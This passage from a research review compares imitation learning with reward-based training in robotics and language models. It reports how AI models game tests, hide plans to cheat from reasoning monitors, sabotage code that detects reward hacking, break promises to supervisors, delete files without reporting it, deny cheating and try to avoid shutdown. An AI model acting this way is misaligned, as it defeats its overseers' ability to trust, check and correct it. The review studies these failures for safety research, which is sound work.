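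Here the student shared the driving with the planner, which made 60% of the decisions in the first round of DAgger, 36% in the second and 21% in the third. Soft plastic tubes lined the track, and a human supervisor stopped any run that was about to end in a crash. Much of the safety thus came from the supervisor, but Pan and colleagues do not report how often the supervisor stepped in. They left the stopped runs out of the training data, which removed the examples closest to a crash.

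| Recorded decisions | Behaviour cloning: share of the run completed | Average speed (m/s) | On-policy imitation: share of the run completed | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100% | 4.97 | – | – |
| 6,000 | 51% | 6.02 | 100% | 6.02 |
| 9,000 | 53% | 5.79 | 100% | 5.89 |
| 12,000 | 69% | 5.95 | 100% | 6.07 |

The planner averaged 6.05 metres per second. The cloned student trained on the least data completed the run because it drove slowly. With more data, the cloned student learned to use the throttle but steered less accurately, and it crashed in a part of the track that the planner's demonstrations rarely covered. Each row is an average of only three test runs, on the track used for training, but the gap is wide and fits the theory of compounding errors.

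Training required little driving. At 50 decisions per second, 12,000 decisions take four minutes, and the planner's model of the car needed another 30 minutes of recorded driving. Pan and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on the car because a single bad decision could break it, and repairs could take weeks. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of imitation, and does not show how long a reward maximiser would have needed or how often it would have broken the car.

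They also doubt that a person could have taught the student on-policy. A driver on loose dirt depends on instant feedback from the car, and a single camera frame does not show how the car is sliding. A person labelling frames one by one will give inconsistent answers, whereas the planner can compute a steering angle from the recorded speed and position.

### Robots that walk by feel

The best-known evidence for robustness in use comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot developed in Zurich. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a teacher in a simulator, rewarding it for moving quickly in the commanded direction. The teacher received the true shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. The student learned from the teacher with DAgger and received only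 the last two seconds of readings from its joints and a motion sensor.

The simulated ground was always rigid, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, moss, thick vegetation and running water without retraining. Lee and colleagues also added a 10-kilogram load, almost a quarter of the robot's weight, which the simulator had never included. With the load, the robot could climb steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while an earlier controller that engineers had designed from a physical model could not climb any. The policy then controlled two robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots search tunnels and buildings and nobody may touch them. It completed four one-hour missions without a failure.

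When a foot catches on a step, the robot lifts that foot higher on the next stride. One front foot rose at most 12.9 centimetres on flat ground but 22.5 centimetres after such a collision. Nobody had programmed this reflex. To find out why it occurred, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the hidden facts from the student's internal signals. After the collision, the second network's estimate of the ground height in front of the robot rose. The student had evidently learned to infer some of the hidden facts that its teacher was given.

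This makes walking well suited to training with a clairvoyant teacher, especially as most stumbles do little harm. But the student does better with a memory of past readings. In a simulated test with a steady sideways push, a student with two seconds of memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than one with only the latest reading.

Four hours without a failure show that a policy trained this way can handle terrain that wasn't in its simulator. They don't put a tight limit on the failure rate, since a robot that failed every 80 minutes on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through four hours. They also don't show that the clairvoyant teacher was responsible. The training also included terrain that became harder as the policy improved, random friction and pushes, and a realistic model of the motors, and any of these could explain the result. Researchers need a *control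 arm*, a robot trained the same way but without the teacher, to isolate the teacher's effect.

Lee and colleagues did train a policy like this, though only in simulation. It had the same kind of network as an imitating student, but learned directly by reinforcement learning with the teacher's reward. It never learned to balance and failed on both slopes and steps, while the student earned a much higher reward. This is good evidence that a clairvoyant teacher can make learning easier. It is weak evidence about robustness, because a policy that can't balance can't be usefully compared with the student on robustness. The policy also used the teacher's training settings, even though the teacher had an easier problem, so it might have done better with settings of its own.

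### The same robot with eyes

A robot that walks by feel has to be cautious, and it will walk off a cliff if commanded to. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, gave ANYmal a height map of its surroundings, built from laser scanners or depth cameras. The teacher, again trained on a reward, received a perfect map along with the friction and the forces on the robot. The student received readings from its body sensors and a map that the researchers deliberately corrupted. In 60% of training episodes the noise was ordinary, in 30% the map was shifted by large amounts, and in 10% the map was practically useless. The student learned to copy the teacher's actions and to reconstruct the true map.

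The finished robot walked a 2.2-kilometre mountain trail in Switzerland, with slopes of up to 38%, in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes listed in a hiking guide. It did not fall, although it stopped for new batteries and to have a shoe reattached. In another test, the researchers covered its sensors and sent it up a short flight of stairs. It bumped into the first step, adjusted its gait and climbed on. The robot could probably cope with faulty sensors largely because it had trained on the corrupted maps, which a reward maximiser could train on as well.

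Miki and colleagues compared this robot with the 2020 version. The new one reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, whereas the old one began to fail at 20 centimetres, and it walked twice as fast on flat ground. Both had learned from clairvoyant teachers, so the comparison measures the value of the height map. It included no student trained directly on reward, though such students can work on real legged robots. Miki and colleagues cite an earlier two-legged robot that learned to climb stairs without cameras by reinforcement learning.

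The robot has a weakness that we would expect from the imitation gap. Near a narrow ledge or a stepping stone, part of the ground is out of view, and the policy acts as if the surface continues, so the robot may step off and fall. Miki and colleagues suggest that a future version could feel for the ground with its foot when the terrain is uncertain. A teacher with a perfect map has no reason to feel for the ground, just as the teacher in the tiger problem had no reason to listen.

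The researchers still had to design a reward, even with a clairvoyant teacher. They tuned many reward terms, for things like posture, slipping and knee collisions, by watching the simulated robot. At one point the simulated stairs had risers that were not quite vertical. The policy exploited the slope, and a student imitating a teacher with this habit would have copied it. The policy then did badly on the real robot, so the researchers had to rebuild the simulated stairs out of boxes.

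Roboticists still combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes HOUND, a Korean four-legged robot whose training includes both reinforcement learning and a distillation stage for perception.

### Fast flight among trees

The drone's teacher in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) was a planner that did not learn from reward. It had a complete three-dimensional map, the drone's exact state and as much computing time as it needed. For each situation, it sampled many short paths and favoured those that avoided obstacles. The student received depth images from a stereo camera, its own speed and orientation, and the direction of the goal.

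If the planner finds good paths to the left and right of a tree, a student that copies it by averaging them will fly into the trunk. Loquercio and colleagues therefore had the student predict three paths at once, each with an estimate of its collision risk, and matched these predictions to the planner's best paths during training. They also kept the planner's paths short, so that the student could predict them from what was in view.

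The student trained entirely in simulation, among schematic trees and simple shapes, so training put no real drone at risk. It made 56 flights in real forests, snowy mountains, ruins and a hangar. In the natural settings, it never crashed at 3 or 5 metres per second. It succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 metres per second and in 60% at 10 metres per second. The failures at 7 metres per second happened because obstacles came into view too late while the drone was turning fast. It had no crashes in human-made surroundings, where the researchers did not fly it faster than 7 metres per second.

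The study compared the student with two planners that used the drone's own sensors. At 10 metres per second in a simulated forest, the student completed 60% of its runs and neither planner completed any. Some of that advantage came from faster computation. On the same desktop processor, the student took about 10 milliseconds to turn an image into a path, compared with 19 and 65 for the planners. It was also less affected by errors in the depth images, having been trained on images with similar errors. A network trained on reward could have both advantages, but the study did not include one.

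At 10 metres per second the teacher often failed too, because it could not find one of the few safe paths even with the complete map. Loquercio and colleagues expect a better planner to be hard to engineer, and see this as an opportunity for methods that learn without a model, such as reinforcement learning.

### Where reward did better

Results from drone racing partly support this. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control, the family of methods that includes the planners in PLATO and the rally car. Reinforcement learning won, which the paper attributes mainly to what each method optimises. The optimal controllers first plan a path and then try to follow it, while reinforcement learning directly optimises progress round the course. A student that copied one of these controllers could inherit the same handicap. The paper didn't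 test such a student, so it shows only that a planner may be a poor teacher at the limit of what a machine can do, and not how imitating a better teacher would compare.

In driving, the case for adding reward began with the limits of recorded demonstrations. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), of the self-driving car company Waymo, found that 30 million examples of expert driving were not enough for behaviour cloning to handle complicated traffic. They added artificially disturbed examples, in which the car left the road or collided, and loss terms that penalised such events and encouraged progress. The resulting policy drove a real car. The added loss terms partly served as a reward, although the training was still supervised.

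Waymo's later study *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded human driving. In the most challenging test scenarios, the combined policy had over 38% fewer failures than one trained by imitation alone. Imitation alone was already good in easy scenarios, which the recordings covered well. Recordings contain few near misses, but a policy that practises can learn from its own. Unlike the rally car's planner, however, the human drivers were not available to correct the student's mistakes. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on recordings alone, but much weaker evidence against on-policy imitation of a clairvoyant teacher.

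Some newer systems learn without a teacher. In *self-play*, many copies of a policy share simulated roads and each learns from reward. The leading example is Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025), which trained a single policy for cars, cyclists and pedestrians without demonstrations. According to *SPACeR* (2025), Gigaflow showed that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving. *SPACeR* also warns that copies of one policy can develop habits that suit each other but surprise human drivers. To prevent this, it rewards the policy for behaving like a model of human traffic, which reintroduces imitation through the reward.

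*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to train driving policies for real traffic in Tartu, Estonia, building on Gigaflow's ideas. The policies nearly always turned from the correct lane, and got through junctions without collisions in the researchers' test scenarios. But they ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other cars to give way. They also performed worse than Gigaflow on public simulator tests. Deployment is still a goal, so the results are not yet evidence about safety on the road.

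Human demonstrations can still help self-play when training covers few maps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often a policy caused a collision among simulated cars that followed a standard traffic model. The rate was 28.9% after self-play on 100 maps. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced it to 16.8%, while adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Using more maps helped much more. Self-play without any demonstrations reduced the rate to 5.8% on 1,000 maps and 3.2% on 10,000.

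A policy that learns from a simulator's road and traffic data still has to be connected to real sensors. *SHRED* (2026), another self-play project, mentions a system called TerraTransfer that links a self-play policy to a network pretrained on images, producing a driver that uses raw sensor input and needs no expert demonstrations. This division of labour resembles that of the walking robots.

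## Recorded cases and experiments on reward exploitation

The self-play cars in Tartu exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and ANYmal's policy exploited a slight slope in the simulated stairs. Researchers have collected such cases for years but have rarely trained an imitator on the same task to see whether it would do better.

### The boat, the ramps and the Lego block

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but they used the game's score as the reward, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human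 players.

OpenAI suggests imitation as one remedy, since nearly all human players try to finish the race, but does not report testing it. The remedy depends on having a human teacher, because a planner that maximised the same score with full knowledge of the game would also head for the lagoon, and a student imitating it would learn to do the same.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had two teams play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would produce skilful tool use, and it did. Hiders built shelters out of boxes, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use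 them.

The agents also exploited the physics engine. Seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, because the simulator let an agent move itself while holding the box it stood on. Some hiders used errors in the collision physics to force the ramps out of the play area. In both cases the reward measured what the designers intended, and the flaw was in the simulator. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues did not train an imitator, but their critic saw the full state during training, so privileged information did not prevent the exploits.

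*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples of reward exploitation. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block, so the arm turned the block upside down. In another, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object and was rewarded by people who judged it through a camera. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. A third robot was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which only the simulator's physics allowed.

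Krakovna and colleagues do not report an imitator for any of these three tasks. Demonstrations would probably have helped with the grasp, because the policy would have copied a person's grasp instead of learning from a person who judged the hand's attempts on camera and could be fooled.

The collection shows how varied these failures are but not how common, because nobody counted the reward maximisers that behaved as intended. Evidence from language models is similarly limited. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observe that most known cases were discovered after the fact, in leading commercial systems where controlled study is impractical. They therefore rebuilt a set of classic grid-world safety tests as text.

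### More capable policies exploit more

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt ran controlled experiments on reward exploitation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained policies to maximise the flawed rewards and also measured the true ones. They then made the policies more capable by using larger networks, training for longer, allowing finer actions or reducing the noise in the observations. The more capable policies often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, so tests on a weaker policy would not have revealed the problem.

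In one traffic task, the policy controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The aim is to keep everyone's journey short, but the reward is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop and block the slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 cars are on the motorway and two are waiting to join. If the two merge, all 22 drive at 20 metres per second. If they stay put, the other 20 drive at 25 and the average speed of all 22 is 500/22, or about 22.7, so blocking the road earns more reward. But if the journey is 1,000 metres long and the two cars wait five minutes before driving it at 25 metres per second, the average journey takes 67 seconds, compared with 50 if they merge immediately.

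The experiment is relevant to the choice of teacher, although it did not include imitation. Less noise in the observations was one of the factors that made policies more capable. A clairvoyant teacher's observations have no noise, so if its reward is flawed, it may be better at finding the flaw.

### Coding models that game their tests

Developers usually reward a coding model for writing a program that passes a set of tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes an OpenAI model that found two ways to make the tests report success without solving the problem. The researchers detected this by using another model, GPT-4o, to monitor its step-by-step reasoning, which often included an explicit plan to cheat. This monitor caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor given only the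 model's actions.

Researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged it for cheating. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor's verdict was now part of the reward, so the model could exploit it too, much as the human judges could be exploited in the grasping task.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports similar behaviour in finished models. The models exploited bugs in METR's scoring even though they could identify this as something users would not want. On one set of research tasks, METR first searched for exploits by looking for implausibly high scores. It then read every run of OpenAI's o3 in the three affected groups of tasks and found far more attempts, because many had failed and had not produced suspicious scores.

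*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offers a rough comparison of training methods, using multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, took these shortcuts substantially more often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 did on the same tasks. This fits the view that imitation limits exploitation. But DeepSeek also used some reinforcement learning on V3, and R1-Zero produces much longer reasoning, so other differences between the models could explain the gap.

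Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of episodes, its scores rose on six measures of misbehaviour that the training had not targeted. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code that detects reward exploitation, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

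When the training prompt included a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the other misbehaviour that had come with cheating fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same with or without this statement, so the harm depended heavily on whether cheating broke the model's instructions.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

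A model that writes good code because users want it behaves like one that writes good code because the grader rewards it, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies on invented news articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another; in the other copy's, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only preferences, because a model that read about other models obeying the grader might imitate them.

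Take one of the styles, such as double quotes. Let a be the share of programs that use it when the documents attribute the preference for it to the grader, and b the share when they attribute that preference to the other party. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

It is positive if the model sides with the grader. Without the reversal, a well-meaning model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

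Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence tended to rise during the run. Pairs of documents that did not involve the grader, such as users versus EU law, showed little change. In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents stated that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% if they stated that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finished tasks rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and about 68 late in the run.

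The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed that the grader rewards finished tasks. Its honesty in the other condition seems to have depended on what it thought would earn reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after it was deliberately trained to exploit rewards. The average shift towards the grader grew from 33 to 86 percentage points. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Neither study included a model trained by on-policy distillation, so they do not show whether imitation would have avoided the problem in o3.

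### Why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since it works wherever there is a grader. Developers often vary the training to stop a policy from relying on quirks of one environment, but if the prediction is right, this could also encourage the policy to rely on the grader.

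*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If T_t is the average level of a trait in the model's answers after t updates, then

$$T_{t+1}-T_t=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t,s).$$

Here s is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, and ω_t is the factor by which the update multiplies the answer's probability. Suppose 20% of answers contain reasoning about the grader, and an update makes these answers 1.4 times as likely and all others 0.9 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.08, so the share of answers with the trait rises to 28%. The equation holds whether the trait helped earn the reward or was a hitchhiker, meaning that it merely occurred in answers that earned the reward for some other reason.

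How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it already is. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, a behaviour that appears in a fraction p of answers gains weight in each batch in proportion to p · Ā, where Ā is its average advantage in reward. A behaviour in 20% of answers with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.1 units, while one in 1% of answers with an advantage of 1.5 gains 0.015. A behaviour that appears in no answers gains nothing, however high its reward would be.

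Supervised fine-tuning largely determines these starting fractions. The Beam researchers found that behaviour after fine-tuning helps predict behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that how often a behaviour occurs can change dramatically during reinforcement learning. Demonstrations that leave out exploitation can therefore make it less likely. Demonstrations can also supply the first examples for reward to amplify, as the documents about cheating did in Anthropic's experiment.

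### How often the newest models cheat

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward exploitation test measures how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

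The table combines figures from Gray Swan with figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
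| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test compares models but does not follow one developer's models over time. Being new evidently does not stop a model from cheating, since Gray Swan published its results for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra within a week of each other, and Hydrogen cheated more than 20 times as often. OpenAI made a comparison over time by running two of its models on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, from the choice of data to how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. If that is right, better rewards account for some of the improvement,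 and a developer can reduce exploitation without abandoning reward.

Low rates in tests may also understate cheating by a model that recognises when it is being tested. The newsletter Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated. Models may also cheat more on harder tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test in July cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the test, had not prompted any of them to cheat. It used a language model to look for forbidden actions and treats its counts as lower bounds because that monitor can miss some.

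### The attack on KataGo

A policy trained on a flawless reward can still fail badly against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs and far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays ordinary Go badly.

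An adversarial program trained against KataGo lets it form a ring of stones round one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until it is too late, a mistake that human players would rarely make. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the adversary had not trained against, and a strong amateur learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

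It is tempting to count this against reward maximisation, since KataGo trains by playing itself for the reward of winning. But its network learns to choose moves by imitation. At each position, a search looks ahead through many possible continuations and produces a probability π_search(a) for each move a. The network's own probabilities π_θ(a) then move towards these, by reducing

$$-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

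The games come from the program's own play, so this is close to on-policy imitation. The search is a slow teacher, like those of Ross and Bagnell, not a clairvoyant one, because both players in Go see the whole board. The reward trains a second output of the network, which predicts the winner and guides the search.

KataGo probably failed because such rings rarely came up when it played itself, so neither its search nor its network had learned to judge them. This is not reward exploitation, because winning was what the designers wanted. On-policy training protects a student against the situations that its own mistakes lead to, but an opponent can create others. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried several defences, including repeated training against new attackers, but could still train opponents that beat every defended program.

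### Faults that a student copies

A student can learn to cheat by imitating the answers of a reward maximiser that already cheats, even if the student receives no reward. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and other models on about a thousand harmless demonstrations, using plain behaviour cloning. In each demonstration, a user asks for something like a short poem or a simple function and mentions how the answer will be graded. The demonstrated answer meets the grading criteria without giving the user what they wanted.

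The students, trained by imitation, also exploited grading methods in tasks unlike those in the demonstrations. When they could choose their own grader, they tended to pick a less knowledgeable one. GPT-4.1 also showed misbehaviour unrelated to grading, such as trying to avoid being shut down. Because the demonstrations were deliberately bad, the experiment does not show how much cheating a student would learn from a teacher that cheats only occasionally.

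MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) retells a case from OpenAI's own training. A reward model that OpenAI had built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune new models. Although these answers were not deliberate demonstrations of the fixation, the new models acquired it by imitation.

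*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing a teacher's bad answers before the student sees them does not always protect the student. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on these sequences named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, training on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned. Its students gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

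The effect appeared when the student and teacher came from the same original model, and generally disappeared when they did not. A simplified version of the paper's theorem explains why. Suppose both models start with the same weights and further training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. One training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

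$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Overall, the step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. It usually points partly towards the teacher, so the student can pick up changes that do not appear in the data, although it may move away from the teacher in some respects. If the two models start from different weights, they do not share the same J and the argument no longer applies.

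A planner that teaches a robot shares no weights with its student, so it can pass on only faults that show in its actions or value estimates. Language models are more exposed to hidden faults because teacher and student are often closely related. In the self-distillation method of Zhao and colleagues, they are copies of one model, and many other developers distil within a single family of models. If the teacher learned to exploit its reward, checking its answers for cheating may not be enough to protect the student.

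Models also seem to pick up undesirable traits from their teachers in commercial training. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Two of the traits, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training answers. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which removing the answers left the traits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts made them disappear. They do not know which features of the data carry the traits. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

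## Arguments that an imitator stays within what its teacher would do

The main safety argument for imitation is that the student should not develop faults its teacher lacks, though it can copy the faults its teacher has, as models trained on demonstrations of cheating did. A reward maximiser repeats whatever scores well, including acts that nobody thought of, whereas an imitator is penalised for any act its teacher would not perform. If a human teacher would never silence a fire alarm by cutting its wires, a good imitator won't either, even if a badly written reward would have rewarded silence.

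*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this argument to human extinction. No human has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so better imitation should make this outcome less likely. Two earlier papers tried to turn the general idea into theorems.

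### A learner that cannot change its examples

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, distinguish strategic harm, where a learner changes the world to score better, from harm that is a side effect. Their example of strategic harm is a fleet of self-driving cars whose reward combines avoiding accidents, keeping up with the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When the confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off at exactly the legal speed, because carrying passengers isn't part of the reward. An example of a side effect is unrest caused by cars that work as intended but put drivers out of work.

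The definition uses a *verifier*, which labels each sequence of states as acceptable to people or not. A learner is non-strategic if it learns in a closed environment, such as a simulator, and its policy produces acceptable sequences there with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that learning from a fixed data set is always non-strategic, provided that the data were acceptable to begin with. They treat the data set as an environment that draws an example (x, y) at random, shows the learner x and records its answer h(x). The answer has no effect on which examples come up, so

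$$P_h(x,y)=P(x,y)\quad\text{for every } h.$$

The verifier looks only at the examples, so its verdict is the same whatever the learner answers.

The theorem covers behaviour cloning, but it guarantees little about the finished policy. It holds for every h, including one that would steer into a wall, because h's actions don't change the data set. It doesn't cover on-policy imitation, where the student's actions determine which situations the teacher labels next.

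For policies that learn by acting in a simulator, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose instead that a person watch sample runs and check that all of them are acceptable. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes ln(20)/0.01 ≈ 300 runs. People can test a reward maximiser in the same way, so the test gives imitation no advantage. The test also requires people to recognise harm when they see it, and they might not if, for example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy slowly made them less intelligent.

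### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied what an imitator does in use. Their setting has no episodes, so the imitator never gets a fresh start after a mistake. It keeps a list Π of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it watches the demonstrator act. At each step it takes the models that are still reasonably probable, Π_α, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

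$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi'(a\mid h).$$

These minima usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability θ the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model gives braking a probability of 0.7 and swerving 0.3, while another gives 0.5 to each. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.5, swerves with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2.

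If the true model is in Π_α, the minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's probability for the action. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times that probability, so the action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If θ never exceeds 4% over 100 steps, any outcome of those steps is at most 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 51 times as likely. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator would have a chance of at most about 1 in 20,000 under the imitator.

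The paper's theorem is much weaker than this example because it bounds the rate of asking only on average. It guarantees that events become unlikely under the imitator only if they are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator. With two actions, 100 steps, a prior probability of 0.1 for the true model and α = 0.001, the bound is informative only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about 10^−74,000, so the theorem is best seen as a proof of principle.

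In a small simulation with more encouraging results, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom would quit if they could tell that the choices were wrong. Over about 12,300 requests, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of 487 times (4%), and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. However, the imitator's half a million candidate models included an exact model of the agent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that no list of models is likely to include an exact match for a real person.

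### Imitating someone who plans

People plan, so a program that imitates them well may have to plan too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that the program will learn a slightly wrong version of this planning. For instance, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the program learns to plan with no such limit. It might then seek power or resources, since these help with almost any long-term goal.

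Cohen and Hutter reply that an advanced imitator has to fit all of its data, and that unlimited planning is a poor explanation of human behaviour. Even people who work very hard at something never take over the world to ensure they succeed. A model in which people plan perfectly in a few situations but behave normally in the rest would be needlessly complicated. Krueger is himself unsure how serious the problem is, and suggests that small errors in imitation may be harmless.

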